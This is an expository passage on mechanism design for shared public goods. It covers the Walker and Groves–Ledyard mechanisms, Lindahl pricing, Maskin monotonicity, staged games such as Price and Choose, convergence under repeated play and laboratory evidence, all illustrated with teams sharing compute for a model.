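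Walker's mechanism provides only the first of these. If team 2 sends its equilibrium message of 5 but teams 1 and 3 send 5 and −1 instead of −1 and 5, team 2 pays 90 for nine units that it values at 63. It could have avoided the loss if it had known what the others would send. Later designs prevent some of these outcomes, including bills that exceed what an agent owns.

Walker's equilibrium is not a strong one, because two teams can also cooperate at the third's expense. If team 1 lowers its message to −2 and team 2 raises its message to 6, the level remains nine but the prices become 3, −3 and 12. Teams 1 and 2 each gain 9, and team 3's bill rises from 90 to 108, at least until it reacts.

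### A team that is paid to take part

Team 2 receives 18 for using a model that it already values at 63, and it would take part without the payment. The payment is needed because team 2 would rather stop at eight units. At any positive price it would ask for fewer than eight, so only a negative price can make it ask for nine. That price then applies to all nine units, including the early ones that team 2 finds valuable.

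Team 3 may well object, since its bill of 90 covers five sixths of the cost and helps fund the payment to team 2. The negative price depends on the extra training harming team 2. If team 2 could keep using a smaller version of the model, compute beyond eight units would be worth nothing to it instead of reducing its value. The best level would then be 9.5 units, at prices of 3, 0 and 9, so team 2 would use the model free of charge. An operator who dislikes paying a user may do better to offer a smaller version than to change the mechanism.

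### Hurwicz's theorem

According to *The Walker-Groves-Ledyard Mechanism*, Hurwicz also proved that a mechanism whose equilibria are always efficient and individually rational must yield Lindahl allocations, under certain continuity and richness conditions.

The Groves–Ledyard mechanism shows why. At nine units, team 2's marginal value is −2, so its Lindahl bill would be −18, but its tax at γ = 6 is 39. It still gains 24 overall, because the early units are worth a lot to it. Suppose instead that its value is −2y, so every unit harms it by 2. Its marginal value at nine units is still −2, so nine is still the best level and the messages 3, 2 and 4 are still an equilibrium. The operator receives the same messages and charges the same tax, but team 2 now loses 57.

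A mechanism that is individually rational for both kinds of team therefore cannot charge team 2, or any other team, more than its marginal value times the level. These maximum bills add up to exactly the cost, because the marginal values sum to the cost of a unit. If one team paid less than its maximum, another would have to pay more than its own, so each team must pay its Lindahl bill.

The delicate step is showing that the old messages remain an equilibrium when a tangent line replaces the team's concave curve. The tangent lies above the curve elsewhere, so distant levels become more attractive to the team. This does not matter under the Groves–Ledyard tax, because the penalty grows quickly with distance. With less regular bills, a distant message might become worth sending, and the theorem needs its regularity conditions, including continuity, to deal with such cases.

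A practical designer loses little by excluding discontinuous mechanisms. Postlewaite and Schmeidler describe some in which every agent reports everyone's preferences, and the slightest deviation by one agent can lead to a very bad outcome for all.

Richness is the more restrictive condition, because it requires the mechanism to work for a wide range of valuations, including nearly linear ones. If the operator instead knew that every team would gain at least 10 at Lindahl prices, it could use Walker's mechanism and also move 5 from team 3 to team 2, whatever messages the teams sent. The result would be efficient and no team would be worse off than without the model, but the bills would not be Lindahl's. So an operator that knows its users fairly well has more freedom in setting bills than the theorem implies.

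*Competitive Market Mechanisms as Social Choice Procedures* (Hammond, 2004) gives a version for private goods. A rule must pick a Walrasian allocation if it is monotonic, picks a single efficient allocation, leaves nobody worse off than without trade and varies continuously with preferences. A monotonic rule keeps its choice when no agent has come to prefer anything new to it. This version assumes that every trader insists on having some of each good, which does not hold for teams that could do without compute. Without this assumption, the rule may pick a "constrained" Walrasian allocation, in which nobody can ask for more than the total supply. A constrained allocation can differ from an ordinary one only if one trader ends up with the entire stock of some good.

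### Groups of two

Walker's mechanism needs at least three agents. With only two teams, team 1's price could depend only on team 2's message, and team 2's price only on team 1's. The prices would have to add up to the cost whatever messages the teams sent, so neither price could change. Each team would then pay a fixed share of the cost, and with fixed shares an equilibrium rarely exists.

*Balanced outcome functions yielding Walrasian and Lindahl allocations at Nash equilibrium points* (Hurwicz, 1979), a chapter separate from the article on three or more agents, extended the approach to groups of two. *A Simple Market-Like Allocation Mechanism for Public Goods* (Van Essen and Walker, 2015) starts from the observation that with two agents the public-good and private-good problems are essentially the same. A buyer and a seller must agree on one quantity and one price. Two teams that share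 a model must also agree on one quantity, and the price one team pays per unit determines the remainder that the other pays.

In Van Essen and Walker's market version, the buyer and the seller each propose a price and a maximum quantity. If the seller's price is no higher than the buyer's, they trade the smaller of the two quantities at the average of the two prices. Otherwise they do not trade. A trader who makes only proposals it would accept cannot lose, in or out of equilibrium, which is much stronger protection than Walker's mechanism gives. Van Essen and Walker extend this approach to public goods and larger groups.

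However, many other equilibria also appear, including some with no trade. Suppose only teams 1 and 3 share the model. The best level is 9.5 units at prices of 3 and 9, with a surplus of 180.5. But if both teams propose five units at those prices, neither can raise the level alone, and they can remain there with a surplus of 140. They would need to change their proposals together to reach the Lindahl outcome, which is the only strong equilibrium.

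## Which social goals Nash equilibrium can deliver

Groves and Ledyard, Hurwicz, and Walker each designed a formula for one goal, in settings where money can change hands. An operator may have a different goal, such as following a vote or sharing the gains equally. Maskin's *Nash Equilibrium and Welfare Optimality*, circulated from 1977 and published in 1999, largely settled which goals some message game can reach in Nash equilibrium.

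Economists describe the goal as a *social choice rule*, which lists the outcomes the designer would accept for each possible set of preferences. In the running example, the Lindahl rule lists nine units, with prices of 4, −2 and 10 for the three teams.

### Maskin monotonicity

A rule is *monotonic* if, whenever it accepts an outcome a, it continues to accept a after any change in preferences in which a does not fall in any agent's ranking. Outcome a has not fallen in an agent's ranking if every option the agent ranked no higher than a before the change still ranks no higher than a.

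Any rule that a message game implements in Nash equilibrium must be monotonic. Suppose the game has an equilibrium whose outcome is a. Then no agent can reach an outcome it ranks above a by changing only its own message. If preferences change but a does not fall in anyone's ranking, this remains true, so the same messages are still an equilibrium and the game still produces a. The rule must therefore still accept a, or the game does not implement it.

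Many voting rules fail this test. Suppose five teams use a Borda count to choose one of three scheduling policies for a cluster. Each team's first choice gets two points, its second choice gets one point, and its last choice gets none.

| | Three teams rank | Two teams rank | Points for a | Points for b | Points for c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | a, c, b | b, c, a | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| After | a, b, c | b, c, a | 6 | 7 | 2 |

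No message game can implement the Borda count in Nash equilibrium. Suppose five teams choose among policies a, b and c, and each team gives two points to its first choice and one to its second. Three teams rank the policies a, c, b and the other two rank them b, c, a, so a wins. If the three teams move b above c, b wins by 7 to 6. But the three teams still like a best and the other two have not changed their rankings, so any equilibrium messages that led to a before are still an equilibrium, and they still lead to a instead of b.

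Plurality voting has the same problem. If seven teams split 3–2–2 between a, b and c, and the two supporters of c switch to b, then a loses without falling in any team's ranking. More generally, *Implementation Theory* (Maskin and Sjostrom, 2002) shows that if agents may rank the policies in any strict order, and the rule always picks a single winner from at least three possible ones, only a dictatorship can be implemented. Majority rule between two policies is monotonic, so an odd number of teams can use it safely.

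An operator who accepts a small risk of the wrong policy can avoid the problem. Suppose the Borda winner gets a 98% chance and the other two policies 1% each. When the three teams move b above c, they start to prefer a lottery that shifts the 1% from c to b to the original one. Because the original lottery has fallen in their rankings, monotonicity no longer requires the operator to keep it. Maskin and Sjostrom describe the general result, which was discovered by Abreu and Sen and separately by Matsushima. With three or more agents, some game comes as close as the designer likes to any rule based on rankings, provided the agents evaluate lotteries by expected utility and the operator is willing to carry out the unlikely draws.

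### Which bills are possible

Monotonicity is less restrictive when agents can pay one another. At a Lindahl outcome, each team prefers nine units to any other level at its own price. If preferences change but the outcome does not fall in any team's ranking, each team still prefers nine units at its price, so the outcome is still Lindahl, as monotonicity requires.

Sharing the gains equally, however, is not a monotonic rule. Suppose team 3's value is 19y − y²/2 and the other two teams have their usual values. The best level is nine units, which gives a surplus of 202.5, so each team gains 67.5 and team 3 pays 63. Now suppose team 3's value changes to 28y − y². The increase, 9y − y²/2, is greatest at nine units, so nine units has improved for team 3 relative to every other level, and monotonicity requires all the bills to stay the same. But under equal sharing each team would now gain 81,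 and team 3 would have to pay 90.

Laffont and Maskin (1982) showed that, with quasi-linear utility and some regularity conditions, this restriction means the payments in a Nash-implementable rule can depend only on the level of the public good and the agents' marginal values at that level. Groves–Ledyard taxes and Lindahl bills meet this requirement, but a bill based on a team's total benefit does not. *Subgame Perfect Implementation* (Moore and Repullo, 1988) gives an example in which each household values a bridge at 1 and the bridge costs less than the number of households. If one household's value rises to 100, the bridge is still worth building, but a monotonic rule cannot raise that household's contribution.

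### Market allocations at the boundary

Even the market rule fails monotonicity when one trader ends up with the entire supply of a good. *Subgame Perfect Implementation and the Walrasian Correspondence* (Bochet, 2003) gives an example that can be read as two teams trading storage for GPU time. Each team starts with two units of each. Storage costs 2 per unit and GPU time costs 1. Team 1 values the two equally until it has four units of GPU time, after which more GPU time is worth a third as much to it. Team 2 values storage twice as much as GPU time, so at these prices it does not mind which it holds. Team 1 ends up with one unit of storage and all four units of GPU time, and team 2 with the other three units of storage.

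If extra GPU time instead keeps its full value for team 1, the team would like to buy a fifth unit at these prices, so the old division is no longer a market allocation. But there is no fifth unit, and team 1 ranks all the feasible divisions exactly as before, so a monotonic rule would have to keep the old division.

The constrained Walrasian rule from Hammond's theorem fixes this problem because it caps requests, so team 1's best request is four units of GPU time in both cases. Maskin and Sjostrom note that the constrained rule is the smallest monotonic extension of the market rule, and that the Lindahl rule needs a similar fix. Hurwicz's mechanisms avoid the problem only because they allow infeasible allocations off equilibrium.

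### The canonical mechanism

With three or more agents, monotonicity is also sufficient if the rule satisfies *no veto power*, which means that it accepts any outcome that all agents but one rank first. This condition holds automatically when there is money or compute to divide, because each team most wants everything for itself, so no two teams rank the same outcome first. The condition matters more in votes. For example, a rule that accepts only policies that no team ranks below the present one gives every team a veto. Maskin and Sjostrom show that a game can still implement this rule, so the condition is not necessary.

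Maskin proved the result by constructing one game that works for every such rule. In the version that Maskin and Sjostrom present, each of the n agents reports the preferences of the whole group, an outcome, and a whole number from 1 to n. The outcome function has three parts:

1. If all agents report the same preferences and the same outcome, and the rule accepts that outcome for those preferences, the operator carries it out.
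2. If exactly one agent dissents, the operator checks the preferences that the others reported for it. The dissenter gets the outcome it proposes if, according to those preferences, it likes that outcome no better than the agreed one. Otherwise the agreed outcome stands.
3. In all other cases, the operator adds up the numbers and divides by n. The remainder identifies the agent whose proposal the operator carries out, with zero standing for agent n.

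Suppose, for example, that the five teams use a rule that accepts any policy unless they all prefer another one. With the original rankings, all three policies are acceptable. Now suppose every team reports those rankings and proposes c. If the reports are true, no team gains by dissenting. Any of the first three teams could only change the outcome to b, its last choice, and either of the other two could only change it to a, its last choice.

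Now suppose the three teams' true rankings are a, b, c, but everyone still reports the old ones. Policy c is no longer acceptable, because all five teams prefer b. Team 1 can dissent and propose b. The others' reports imply that team 1 likes b less than c, so the operator grants the request and team 1 gains. In general, if the agreed outcome is not acceptable for the true preferences, monotonicity guarantees that some agent can gain by dissenting. Under the Borda count, no team could gain by dissenting from a false consensus on a. Three teams would already have their favourite policy, and the other two rank a last, so the operator would grant them nothing else.

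The third part removes unwanted equilibria in which the agents disagree. An agent can always choose a number that makes it the winner. For example, if the other four teams' numbers add up to 9, team 2 can send 3, which brings the total to 12, and 12 divided by 5 leaves a remainder of 2. Disagreement can therefore be an equilibrium only if all agents, or all but one, already have their favourite outcome. The no-veto-power condition makes that outcome acceptable.

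The game requires every team to know every other team's preferences. Each team must correctly report all the teams' rankings, and five teams with six possible rankings each have 7,776 possible combinations. Saijo showed in 1988 that each team need only report its own ranking and one neighbour's, which reduces the possible reports to 36. Maskin and Sjostrom say that such mechanisms are not meant to be realistic.

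### Objections to integer games

In many versions of the third part, agents may send any whole number and the highest wins. Once they disagree, they have no best reply, because each can always name a higher number. The theory therefore makes no prediction about what happens after a disagreement.

Jackson (1992), in *Implementation in Undominated Strategies*, criticised such "tail-chasing" constructions by showing how many rules they can implement. A message is *dominated* if some other message is never worse for the agent and sometimes better. If agents merely avoid dominated messages, and preferences satisfy a basic condition, every rule can be implemented by some game. The game uses an endless chain of messages, each dominated by the next, so that none survives and the unwanted outcomes disappear. A *bounded* mechanism excludes such chains, because every dominated message in it is dominated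 by an undominated one.

Using remainders keeps the range of numbers finite but allows equilibria in random messages. If the others pick their numbers at random, every remainder is equally likely whatever one team sends, so no number is better than another. The outcome is a lottery over the teams' favourites, and when the teams are dividing a cluster, one team could get nearly all of it. Maskin's modified game eliminates bad random equilibria, but only by returning to numbers without an upper limit.

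*Implementation in undominated strategies by bounded mechanisms* (Mukherjee, Muto and colleagues, 2019) shows that bounded mechanisms can implement the Pareto rule even if agents only avoid dominated messages. *Undominated Nash Implementation in Bounded Mechanisms* (Jackson, Palfrey and Srivastava, 1990) constructs a particularly simple mechanism for economic settings.

In the two-agent version that Maskin and Sjostrom describe, each agent reports both agents' preferences, and gets nothing if its report about the other contradicts the other's own report. An agent may instead offer the other two bundles, and the operator chooses between them according to the other's reported preferences. An agent that makes such an offer gets nothing, so no sensible agent would. Maskin and Sjostrom find it disturbing that the possibility of an offer is still an agent's only reason to report its own preferences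 honestly.

### Announce, challenge and choose

A designer can also let the agents move in turn. A Nash equilibrium of such a game may depend on a threat that an agent would never carry out. *Subgame-perfect equilibrium* excludes such threats by requiring each agent's plan to be best from every point in the game onwards, including points that play never reaches. Moore and Repullo showed that, with this equilibrium concept, games played in turn can implement almost any rule in economic settings, including non-monotonic ones.

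Their general construction still uses integer games, and they admit that it is far from simple. But they also give a much simpler game for public goods with quasi-linear utility. The operator learns the teams' valuations one at a time. For team 3, the moves are as follows:

1. Team 3 announces its A.
2. Team 1 either accepts the announcement, in which case the operator goes on to the next team, or challenges it by naming a different A.
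3. After a challenge, team 3 pays a fine and chooses between two options. A team with the announced A would prefer one of them, and a team with the challenger's A would prefer the other. If the choice supports the challenge, team 1 receives the fine. Otherwise team 1 pays a fine as well, and team 2 receives both. The game ends there.

Suppose team 3's true A is 28 but it announces 22, and team 1 challenges with 28. The operator offers team 3 eight units, or nine units for an extra payment of 8. The ninth unit is worth 5 to a team with an A of 22 and 11 to a team with an A of 28, so team 3 takes it and confirms the challenge. A fine of 500 would far exceed what team 3 could gain by lying. If team 3 had announced 28 and team 1 had challenged with 22, team 3 would again have chosen nine units, and team 1 would have paid a fine too.

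In equilibrium every team is honest and nobody challenges. The operator then knows all the valuations and can charge whatever bills the rule prescribes, including those that split the surplus equally, which no simultaneous message game could implement. This requires only that each team's valuation be known to one other team, a much weaker requirement than the canonical mechanism's.

The game demands more foresight, though, because team 3 must predict that team 1 will challenge a lie, and team 1 must predict what team 3 will choose afterwards. *A Theory of Simplicity in Games and Mechanism Design* (Pycia and Troyan, 2023) studies agents who plan only some of their future moves. In its simplest games, the right move is clearly better whatever happens beyond the agent's planning horizon. Honesty does not meet this standard for a team that plans no further than its own announcement, because lying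 benefits the team if nobody challenges it.

Mistakes are also expensive, because an honest team pays the fine even when the challenge is false. One error by team 1 therefore costs both teams 500. The teams may also agree to undo a bad outcome afterwards, and if they expect to do so, the threat of that outcome no longer deters them. *Implementation and Renegotiation* (Maskin and Moore, 1999) analyses which rules can still be implemented when agents cannot commit not to renegotiate. According to Maskin and Sjostrom, renegotiation is a serious obstacle mainly with two agents. With three or more in an economic setting, the general results still seem to hold, which suits a game where the fines can go to a third team.

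### Price and Choose

*Price & Choose* (Echenique and Núñez, 2022) proposes a staged game with no fines, challenges or integers. With two teams, the first sets a price for each option, positive or negative, so that the prices add up to zero. The second then chooses an option and pays that option's price to the first.

Suppose two teams have to choose one of three scheduling policies, and value them in money as follows.

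| Policy | Team 1's value | Team 2's value | Joint value | Price | Team 1's net gain | Team 2's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 0 | 10 | −4 | 6 | 4 |
| b | 4 | 9 | 13 | 5 | 9 | 4 |
| c | 1 | 3 | 4 | −1 | 0 | 4 |

Team 2's average value across the options is 4. Team 1 sets each option's price at team 2's value for that option minus 4, so team 2 gains 4 whatever it chooses. If team 2 strictly preferred one option, team 1 could earn more by slightly raising that option's price and lowering another's, without changing team 2's choice.

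Team 2 is indifferent, but its choosing a cannot be part of an equilibrium. If it did choose a, team 1 could cut the price of b slightly and raise the price of a to match. Team 2 would then switch to b, and team 1 would gain almost 9 instead of 6. The only equilibrium outcome is b, which has the highest joint value. The budget always balances, because whatever one team pays the other receives.

The first mover takes the whole gain over a random choice of policy. Here team 1 moves first and gets 4 more than its average payoff from a random choice, while team 2 gets only its average. Echenique and Núñez correct this by letting the teams bid for the first move, with the winner paying its bid to the other team. Both teams bid 2 and end up with 7 and 6, whichever moves first.

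With more teams, each one sets prices for the next, the last chooses an option, and every team except the first pays the one before it. The result also holds for two teams for whom money has diminishing value, as long as that value doesn't depend on the policy.

The last team needs to know only its own values, but each team that sets prices must also know the values of the teams that move after it. A small error can hurt the team setting prices. If team 1 believes b is worth 9 to team 2 when it is really worth 8.5, team 2 will reject b at a price of 5 and might choose c, which leaves team 1 with nothing. Team 1 can protect itself by charging 4 for b and adding 0.5 to the other two prices. With the values in the table, b is then better for team 2 by 1.5, and team 1's payoff falls by only 1. Echenique and Núñez use price cuts like this to prove that the efficient option still wins when the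 second team is slightly careless and resolves near-ties against the first.

Uncertainty about preferences is a deeper problem for staged games. Philippe Aghion and co-authors proved in 2012 that if such a game implements a non-monotonic rule, slight uncertainty can create an additional equilibrium with a bad outcome. The bills in Price and Choose are also non-monotonic. If c became worthless to team 2, the team's average value would fall to 3 and the price of b would rise to 6, even though nobody ranked b lower. Echenique and Núñez point out that the 2012 theorem covers games with a finite or countable set of moves, so it does not strictly apply to Price and Choose. They leave open whether their game has the same weakness.

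Echenique and Núñez cite experiments on related games. Subgame-perfect equilibrium predicted behaviour well when one person proposed a shortlist and another chose from it, a procedure much like Price and Choose. But in experiments on dividing an object with payments, second movers tended to act against the first mover. If team 2 did so here, it could choose c without losing anything, unless team 1 had given it a reason to choose b.

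## Whether repeated play reaches the equilibrium

We needed all three teams' valuations to work out the Groves–Ledyard messages of 3, 2 and 4, but no team knows all three. Each team knows its own A and sees the others' messages, so it can find the equilibrium only by adjusting its message from round to round, for example each time the operator plans another training run. If these adjustments make errors grow, the teams may never reach the equilibrium, however efficient it would be. The operator also carries out the outcome of every round, so the teams bear the consequences of their errors even if they eventually reach the equilibrium.

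### How errors grow or shrink

The simplest model of adjustment is *best-reply dynamics*. In each round, every agent sends the message that would have been best against the others' messages in the previous round. Under the Groves–Ledyard tax, a team equates its marginal value with its marginal tax, which gives the best reply

m_i = [A_i − 4 + (γ/3 − 2)S_i] / (2 + 2γ/3),

where S_i is the sum of the other two teams' messages. If S_i rises by one, the best reply changes by

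(γ − 6)/(2γ + 6).

This slope combines two motives. When the others raise their messages, the team wants to lower its own to bring the level back down, but the penalty gives it a reason to raise its own too. The first motive is stronger when γ is below 6 and the second when γ is above 6. At γ = 6 they cancel, so each team's best message does not depend on the others' messages.

Suppose all three teams' messages start one unit too high. Each team then sees the other two messages total two units too many, so its next message is off by twice the slope, or (γ − 6)/(γ + 3). Every further round multiplies the error by the same factor. Errors that sum to zero across the teams shrink for any positive γ, so convergence depends on the common error, which shrinks if γ is above 1.5.

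Under Walker's rule, the best reply is

m_i = (A_i − 4)/2 − ½m_{i+1} − (3/2)m_{i+2},

and a common error is multiplied by −2. Walker's prices depend only on the differences between messages, so a common error leaves them unchanged. Each team sees only that the level is too high, and cuts its own message by enough to offset both of the others. All three do this at once. Changing λ, the multiplier on the message differences, does not help, because those differences are zero for a common error. The calculations of Van Essen and colleagues show that other errors grow too, by about a third per round.

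| Rule | Error multiplied by | Level in round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groves–Ledyard, γ = 1 | −1.25 | 12 | 5.3 | 13.7 | 3.1 |
| Groves–Ledyard, γ = 3 | −0.5 | 12 | 7.5 | 9.8 | 8.6 |
| Groves–Ledyard, γ = 6 | 0 | 12 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Groves–Ledyard, γ = 30 | 0.73 | 12 | 11.2 | 10.6 | 10.2 |
| Walker | −2 | 12 | 3 | 21 | −15 |

A very high γ makes convergence slow because each team mostly copies the others' mistakes. At γ = 100, the error shrinks by only 9% per round.

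People may respond to more than the last round, which can make play converge. If the teams at γ = 1 reply to the average of the last two rounds, the swings partly cancel and the error shrinks by about a fifth per round instead of growing. The same averaging does not stabilise Walker's rule.

### Contraction and supermodularity

A designer does not know exactly how the agents will adjust, so a condition that covers many ways of adjusting would be useful. In *Designing Stable Mechanisms for Economic Environments*, Healy and Mathevet propose *contraction*, which requires the best replies to any two sets of messages to be closer together than those messages were, by at least some fixed percentage.

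A simple test is to add up the absolute slopes of an agent's best reply to each of the others' messages. If the total stays below some number less than one for every agent, the largest error shrinks each round. Groves–Ledyard at γ = 3 passes the test because each team's slopes are −0.25 and −0.25, which gives a total of 0.5. Walker's rule fails it because the slopes are −0.5 and −1.5, which gives a total of 2.

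A game with contractive best replies has exactly one equilibrium. Healy and Mathevet prove that a large family of adjustment processes leads to it, including replies to the last round and to an average of recent rounds. The main requirement is that agents eventually stop reacting to the distant past. Agents who weigh several possible messages by their probabilities also converge if their utility is concave in their own message, as it is under the Groves–Ledyard tax in our example.

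Earlier work relied on *supermodularity*, which in these games means that an agent's best reply never falls when another agent raises its message. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts proved in 1990 that if messages are also bounded, adaptive players end up between the lowest and highest equilibrium. Play therefore converges if there is only one equilibrium, but the result rules out few outcomes if the lowest and highest are far apart.

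Healy and Mathevet give an example in which two players choose numbers between −100 and 100. If each player's best reply is half the other's number, both converge to zero. If it is twice the other's number, the game is still supermodular, but players who start at 1 move to 2, 4, 8 and so on until they reach 100. This game has equilibria at −100, 0 and 100, so the theorem guarantees only that play ends up somewhere in the permitted range. Without the limits, zero is the only equilibrium, and players who start anywhere else move away from it forever. The best replies slope upward in both cases, so convergence depends on the size of the slopes rather than their sign.

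In the running example, the Groves–Ledyard mechanism is contractive when γ is above 1.5 but supermodular only when γ is at least 6. The thresholds are 30 and 80 in a five-person design that several laboratory studies have used. Healy and Mathevet report that subjects did not converge at γ = 1, converged very slowly at γ = 10, and converged rapidly from γ = 30. This suggests that supermodularity is a stronger condition than convergence requires. It may still help, since convergence was generally faster at higher values of γ, although it began to slow again at γ = 260.

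### What the designer must know to choose γ

The operator can choose γ without knowing the teams' A's, but it needs to know how quickly their marginal values fall. Suppose team i's value is A_i y − a_i y², and a is the largest of the a_i. Healy (2005), in *Learning Dynamics for Mechanism Design*, gives the thresholds for n agents:

- contraction: γ > a·n(n − 2)/(n − 1)
- supermodularity: γ > 2an.

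With three teams and a = 1, these are the 1.5 and 6 found above. If the operator sets γ = 6 assuming a = 1, but every team's a is really 5, then γ is below the contraction threshold of 7.5. An error shared by all the teams is then multiplied by −1.14 each round, so they move away from the equilibrium.

The operator could choose a much higher γ to be safe, but convergence would then be slow and each team would gain little from working out its best reply. Healy and Jain looked for alternatives by extending the Groves–Ledyard construction to a wider family of preferences. They found more complex mechanisms but concluded that the original is still the most appealing because it is simple and stable.

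Mechanisms that charge Lindahl prices also need a lower limit on the curvature of valuations. A price increase of 1 makes a team want half a unit less if its marginal value falls by 2 with each unit, but 50 units less if its marginal value falls by only 0.02. Healy and Mathevet prove that no Lindahl mechanism can be contractive for all valuations if some of them may be arbitrarily close to straight lines. They acknowledge that the designer must know a lot about the possible preferences.

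All of this assumes quasi-linear utility, where the value of money does not change with wealth. In a 1987 thesis that built on James Jordan's 1986 result for markets, Kim studied a broad class of preferences where it can change. Kim showed that every well-behaved mechanism that reaches Lindahl allocations is unstable for at least one set of preferences in that class. An operator whose users have tight budgets therefore cannot assume that a mechanism will be stable just because it is stable with quasi-linear utility.

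### Why one number per agent is not enough

*The Walker-Groves-Ledyard Mechanism* summarises a theorem by Healy and Mathevet that applies even when utility is quasi-linear. Under the continuity and richness conditions of Hurwicz's theorem, no mechanism in which each agent reports only one number can be efficient, individually rational and stable, where stable means contractive. Efficiency and individual rationality together require Lindahl allocations, so the theorem implies that a one-number Lindahl mechanism cannot be contractive.

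If the possible valuations are varied enough, every set of messages is an equilibrium for some valuations. The mechanism must therefore charge Lindahl bills at every set of messages. Each team must pay a price times the level, with no penalty, and its own message must not affect its price. The teams' prices must always add up to the cost of a unit.

Now suppose that the level in our example is the sum of the messages and that team 1 raises its message by one. Team 1's own price stays the same, so if team 2's price rises, team 3's must fall by the same amount. To restore the level, the team whose price rose cuts its message by a little more than one, and the other cuts by a little less. The price changes are equal and opposite and the teams' marginal values fall at the same rate, so the two cuts add up to exactly two. The same is true of an error by any other team. An error in the total is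 therefore multiplied by −2 each round under any price rule, including Walker's circle of teams.

The Groves–Ledyard mechanism avoids this by penalising each team for its own message, but it gives up individual rationality. The theorem may not apply if the operator knows its users well. Healy and Mathevet note that when there are only a few possible sets of valuations, the bills need to be right at only a few sets of messages. The designer can then set the bills for other messages to make the mechanism stable, but has less freedom to do so as the range of valuations grows.

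### Kim's and Chen's mechanisms

Another way out is to ask for two numbers. In a mechanism that Kim published in 1993, each team sends a request, r_i, and a prediction of the final level, p_i. The operator provides the sum of the requests, y, and team i pays

t_i = [κ/n − (sum of the others' requests) + (sum of the others' predictions)/n]y + ½(p_i − y)².

The last term is a penalty for a wrong prediction. In equilibrium every prediction is correct, so nobody pays the penalty and the bills equal Lindahl's. In the example, all three teams predict 9 and request 3, −3 and 9.

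No equilibrium includes predictions that differ from the level, so prices need not add up to the cost when predictions are wrong. Kim's rule uses this freedom to dampen overreactions. If every team requests one unit too many, each team's price falls by 2, so each cuts its next request by two units instead of three, as it would under Walker's rule. Prices then rise again as the predictions catch up with the level. If the predictions start at 9 and the requests put the level at 12, the next levels are 6, 11, 8.3 and 8.6. The swings shrink by about 18% per round on average. Kim proved that the process is stable when agents continuously adjust their messages in the direction that increases their utility, and Van Essen and colleagues proved that it is stable under best replies in this example.

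The economist Yan Chen generalised Kim's mechanism in 2002 by adding two parameters, α and δ. The first multiplies the effect of the others' requests and predictions on a team's price. The second charges each team for the others' prediction errors as well, at δ/2 times the sum of their squared errors. Kim's mechanism has α = 1 and δ = 0. With the three teams' valuations, Chen's mechanism is supermodular if α lies between 2δ + 3 and 3δ, so δ must be at least 3. Healy and Mathevet report that Chen's mechanism is also contractive under her parameter restrictions, so the weakness of supermodularity does not matter here.

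Neither mechanism balances the budget off equilibrium, and Chen's price reactions can make the gap very large. Suppose again that each team requests one unit too many and predicts 9. The compute costs 144. Under Kim's rule the teams pay 85.5, which leaves the operator 58.5 short. Under Chen's rule with α = 21 and δ = 8, each team's price falls by 42, and the operator has to pay the teams 1,138.5 and also cover the compute cost. The total shortfall of 1,282.5 is more than five times the largest possible surplus of 243.

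Healy and Mathevet designed a mechanism that avoids this. Each agent sends two numbers, a requested level and a guess of the next agent's request, scaled down slightly. The operator provides the average of the requests and penalises each agent for errors in its own guess and in the previous agent's guess about it. With at least five agents, extra transfers balance the budget whatever messages the agents send. The resulting formula is complicated, and the penalties and price reactions must be extreme if the range of possible curvatures is wide.

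### The Walker–Groves–Ledyard hybrid

*The Walker-Groves-Ledyard Mechanism* keeps the single number and tries to reduce the losses instead. The hybrid adds Walker's price adjustment to the Groves–Ledyard tax, so that team i's price per unit is κ/n + λ(m_{i−1} − m_{i+1}) and the penalties and rebates stay the same. The budget still balances whatever messages the teams send. The mechanism is stable if

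λ/γ < 1/n and γ > nη/(1 − nλ/γ),

where η is an upper limit on how fast any agent's marginal value falls. In our example η is 2, so if λ is a sixth of γ, any γ above 12 is enough.

In the example with A's of 22, 10 and 34, team 2 values the model at only 9. At γ = 24, the ordinary Groves–Ledyard tax leaves it 30 worse off than staying out would. Adding the Walker term with λ = 4 cuts this loss to about 2 if team 2's price rises with team 1's message and falls with team 3's. If teams 1 and 3 swap places in the circle, the loss is about 40. The average loss over the two arrangements is 21, which is less than under the ordinary tax, but the operator does not know in advance whether it has chosen the arrangement with the smaller loss.

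*The Walker-Groves-Ledyard Mechanism* proves a general version of this result. For a suitable class of stable hybrids, the agent with the lowest marginal value does better than under the Groves–Ledyard tax, averaged over all arrangements of the other agents. This is an improvement for an operator who writes rules for many different groups, but it does not protect a team that ends up in an unfavourable position. Neighbours could also collude, since each one's message directly affects another's price. The theorem relies on a high γ, which again weakens the incentive to choose a message carefully.

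| Mechanism | Numbers per agent | Protects against losses in equilibrium | Stable with quasi-linear utility | Budget balances off equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groves–Ledyard | 1 | No | If γ is high enough | Yes |
| Walker | 1 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hybrid | 1 | No, but smaller losses on average | If γ is high enough and λ is small | Yes |
| Kim | 2 | Yes | In the running example | No |
| Chen | 2 | Yes | With suitable α and δ | No |
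| Healy–Mathevet | 2 | Yes | If curvature is within known limits | With five or more agents |

### Groves–Ledyard in the laboratory

In early experiments with Groves–Ledyard taxes, Vernon Smith in 1979 and Ronald Harstad and Michael Marrese soon afterwards paid subjects only once the whole group had agreed on an outcome, so subjects could send misleading messages at no cost. Chen and Plott instead paid subjects for every round, which is closer to how an operator would bill its users every week.

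They ran four experiments, each with a group of five undergraduates at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech). Each group played about 25 paid rounds at γ = 1 and about 25 at γ = 100, and two groups started with γ = 100. The public good cost 5 per unit, and the efficient level was five units. Tastes varied widely, and one subject in each group lost money on every unit.

| | γ = 1 | γ = 100 |
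|---|---|---|
| Average efficiency | 91.1% | 97.7% |
| Rounds at the efficient level | 28% | 47% |
| Messages equal to the equilibrium message | 38% | 80% |
| Messages that were best replies to the last round | 40% | 80% |
| Messages that were best replies to the average of all earlier rounds | 52% | 81% |

Efficiency was high even at γ = 1, when most messages were not at equilibrium. Penalties only move money between subjects, so they do not reduce the group's total. The surplus also changes little near the best level. In our three-team example, providing eight or ten units instead of nine loses about 1% of the surplus. The share of equilibrium messages is therefore a better measure than efficiency of whether the subjects found the equilibrium.

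Chen and Plott's reply coefficients imply that play would have been unstable at γ = 1 if subjects had given their best reply to the last round, with errors growing by about 40% per round. The subjects' play did not diverge in this way. Replies to an average of past rounds fitted their choices better, and averaging dampens the swings. Their messages were also limited to whole numbers within a set range.

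### Five mechanisms compared

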